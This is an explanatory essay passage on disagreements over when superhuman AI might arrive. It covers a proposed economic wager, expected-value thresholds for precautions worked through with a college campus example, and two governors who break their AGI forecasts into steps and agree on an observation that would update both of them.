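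Both demands are reasonable, but they should apply to both sides. A court needs a burden of proof because it has to pick a winner even when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas someone estimating a probability can say the odds are about even. Accepting Alexander's default may also help the doubter's case, because under Lindy's rule, a trend that began in 2019 has less than an even chance of lasting ten more years.

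The burden of proof should depend on how strong a claim is, not on who makes it. "Inevitable" and "never" both need an argument that rules out every exception. "Probably by 2040" and "probably not by 2040" need a rough model of what drives progress, how long those drivers will last and what might replace them. "At least a 1% chance by 2040" needs much less support.

### A wager about the economy

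A bet can also force people to be precise. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who doubts the larger claims about AI, offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would stay roughly normal until 14 February 2029. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explains that he chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

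DeBoer would win only if every one of a long list of conditions held. zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, lists some of them:

- unemployment of no more than 18%
- at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force
- total output between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026, after inflation
- no official occupational category losing half its jobs

zeshen would take deBoer's side on all of these except the last, because some occupations are so small that one of them could easily halve. On Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market, traders put the chance that all the conditions would hold at about 60%.

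The wager is precise, but it wouldn't test the main disagreement. Alexander's dates in Astral Codex Ten imply only about a 30% chance of AGI by February 2029, so he could expect deBoer to win and still give AGI an even chance by 2034. AI could also become very capable well before it transforms the economy. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, one forecaster expects AI capable of producing 30% annual growth within 10 to 15 years, but expects the growth itself to take about 20 years or slightly more. Even with such AI, this forecaster is only 70% to 80% sure that the growth would follow. A good bet has to be on an outcome to which the two people would assign clearly different odds.

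### When the 50% line changes a decision

People often argue about whether superhuman AI is more likely than not when their decision doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* · *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *p* · *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

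Suppose a college is planning a new campus for training accountants. If generally superhuman AI exists by 2040, nobody will want the training and the college will lose $20 million. For an extra $1 million, it can design the building to be easy to turn into flats, which would prevent the loss. The extra money is worth spending if the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is above $1 million / $20 million, or 5%. A governor who thinks the chance is 40% and one who thinks it is 60% should both vote to spend it, and they don't need to discuss AI any further to decide.

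Now suppose the building can't be converted, and the only way to avoid the loss is to sell the land and give up $10 million of earlier profits. The threshold rises to 50%, so the two governors should vote differently.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents | Threshold | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convertible building | $1 million | $20 million | 5% | yes | yes |
| convertible building, with a one in four chance of finding a buyer | $1 million | $5 million on average | 20% | yes | yes |
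| selling the land | $10 million | $20 million | 50% | no | yes |
| selling the land at a heavy discount | $16 million | $20 million | 80% | no | no |

The formula uses the probability of the loss, which can be much lower than the probability of superhuman AI. Suppose superhuman AI would ruin the campus in only one case in ten, because people would still want human accountants in the others. The governors who put superhuman AI at 40% and 60% would then put the loss at 4% and 6%, and they would disagree even about the convertible building. Whether the difference between 40% and 60% matters therefore depends on the rest of the calculation.

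*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarises an interview in which Cowen argued that people who worry about AI are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. Under this framework, a risk that is far from certain can still justify a precaution with little downside, because the threshold can be 5% or lower. But the loss of freedom is a real objection, because it raises *C* and therefore the threshold.

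Irreversible measures need extra care because they rule out waiting for better evidence. But waiting can also be irreversible. MIRI argues that governments that want to prevent superintelligence will have to act before anyone can be sure how much time is left.

### Acting on a 1% chance

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that even a small probability of superintelligence justifies research and precautions now. Nothing in principle prevents people from building it, and we can't be confident that it is more than ten years away, so we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five. We also can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long. A 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade is a serious near-term risk that we shouldn't neglect.

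The argument doesn't require superhuman AI to be more likely than not, so someone who thinks it is only 20% likely by 2040 can accept every step. It also supports much weaker measures than some people want. A 1% chance may justify paying for research and emergency plans, but it doesn't by itself justify banning a technology that could bring large benefits.

Some critics think the 1% is too high. One AI researcher argues that superintelligence has far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any given decade unless we have strong evidence for it, and that present models lack basic abilities such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Another critic puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. Disagreement over such small probabilities can matter more than disagreement between 40% and 60%. If we value humanity's survival at only a hundred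 years of present world output, it is worth about $11,000 trillion. A 1% chance that superintelligence arrives and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity give an expected loss of $11 trillion. If the chance of extinction is instead one in ten million, the expected loss is $1.1 billion, which is less than many data centres cost.

People who disagree about how likely superintelligence is have to argue about the reasons behind their numbers, because waiting won't settle the question. If ten years pass without superintelligence, someone who gave it a 1% chance and someone who gave it a 0.001% chance will both seem to have been right. Seven years of rapid progress and the money now going into AI make it very hard to defend a chance as low as 0.001%.

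A related worry is that anyone could demand money by describing a large enough disaster, since even a minute probability multiplied by an enormous loss is a large number. This is a good reason to ignore a threat when the only argument for taking it seriously is its size. The worry has less force when the probability is 1%, which is high enough that no airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing.

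If a government takes precautions against any risk above 5%, and the risks are all just above that threshold, about nineteen in twenty precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each decision may have been correct, but the public will see many false alarms and may ignore the next warning. The threshold should be higher to account for this loss of trust.

The precaution may also fail. If it prevents only a share *e* of the expected loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*e* · *L*). If the threshold is 5% for a precaution that always works, it rises to 50% for one that prevents only a tenth of the loss. The AI researcher who rejects Chappell's 1% also makes this objection, arguing that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that many companies and governments already work on the problem. Cowen fears that slowing down in America would let China take the lead.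 If that made the outcome worse, *e* would be negative, and no probability of superhuman AI would justify the precaution.

### A believer and a doubter

Suppose two of the college's governors, Nadia and Peter, have to vote on whether to sell the land. Nadia says that AI has been improving for seven years and that nothing rules out superhuman AI soon. Peter replies that all exponential growth eventually levels off and that nobody can predict technology. They have shown only that superhuman AI is possible and that progress will stop at some point.

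The two sides start again by agreeing on what the claim is: AI will become generally superhuman by the end of 2040, through any route. They state the chance of this both overall and if nobody imposes a lasting halt. Each side then gives a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Nadia | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Money, chips, electricity and data hold out | 0.90 | 0.90 |
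| Measured progress continues | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| It carries over to general ability | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Nobody imposes a lasting halt | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Superhuman AI by 2040 | 65% | 36% |
| The same, if nobody halts the work | 68% | 38% |

They now see that they hardly disagree about sigmoids. If Peter accepted Nadia's figure for the third step and kept his others, he would be at 58%, so that step accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Nadia thinks AI's weak judgment is a temporary lag, since it improved noticeably within a year. Peter thinks that AI learns best where a program can check the answer, and that a program can't do this for most important work.

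Next, they look for an observation that would change both their minds. In November 2026, no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the tasks taken from Epoch's own work. Nadia and Peter agree to ask whether, by the end of 2028, the best models meet that standard on more than half of the same tasks, graded the same way. They put the chance of this at 80% if progress will carry over to general ability and 30% if it won't. For simplicity, they assume that the result affects only the third step.

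| | Nadia | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 65% | 36% |
| If the models pass | 74% | 53% |
| If the models fail | 43% | 16% |

Both of them would be above 50% after a pass and below it after a failure. Each has therefore named a result that would reverse their view, and they have written down how much it should count before either knows the outcome.

The college still has to decide whether to sell the land or build on it. Selling is worthwhile if the probability is above 50%, so today Nadia would vote to sell and Peter would vote to build. By the end of 2028 they would vote the same way, whatever the result. Waiting for the result would save the college about $400,000 on average by Nadia's estimate and about $310,000 by Peter's. If a two-year delay costs less than about $310,000, both should vote to wait.
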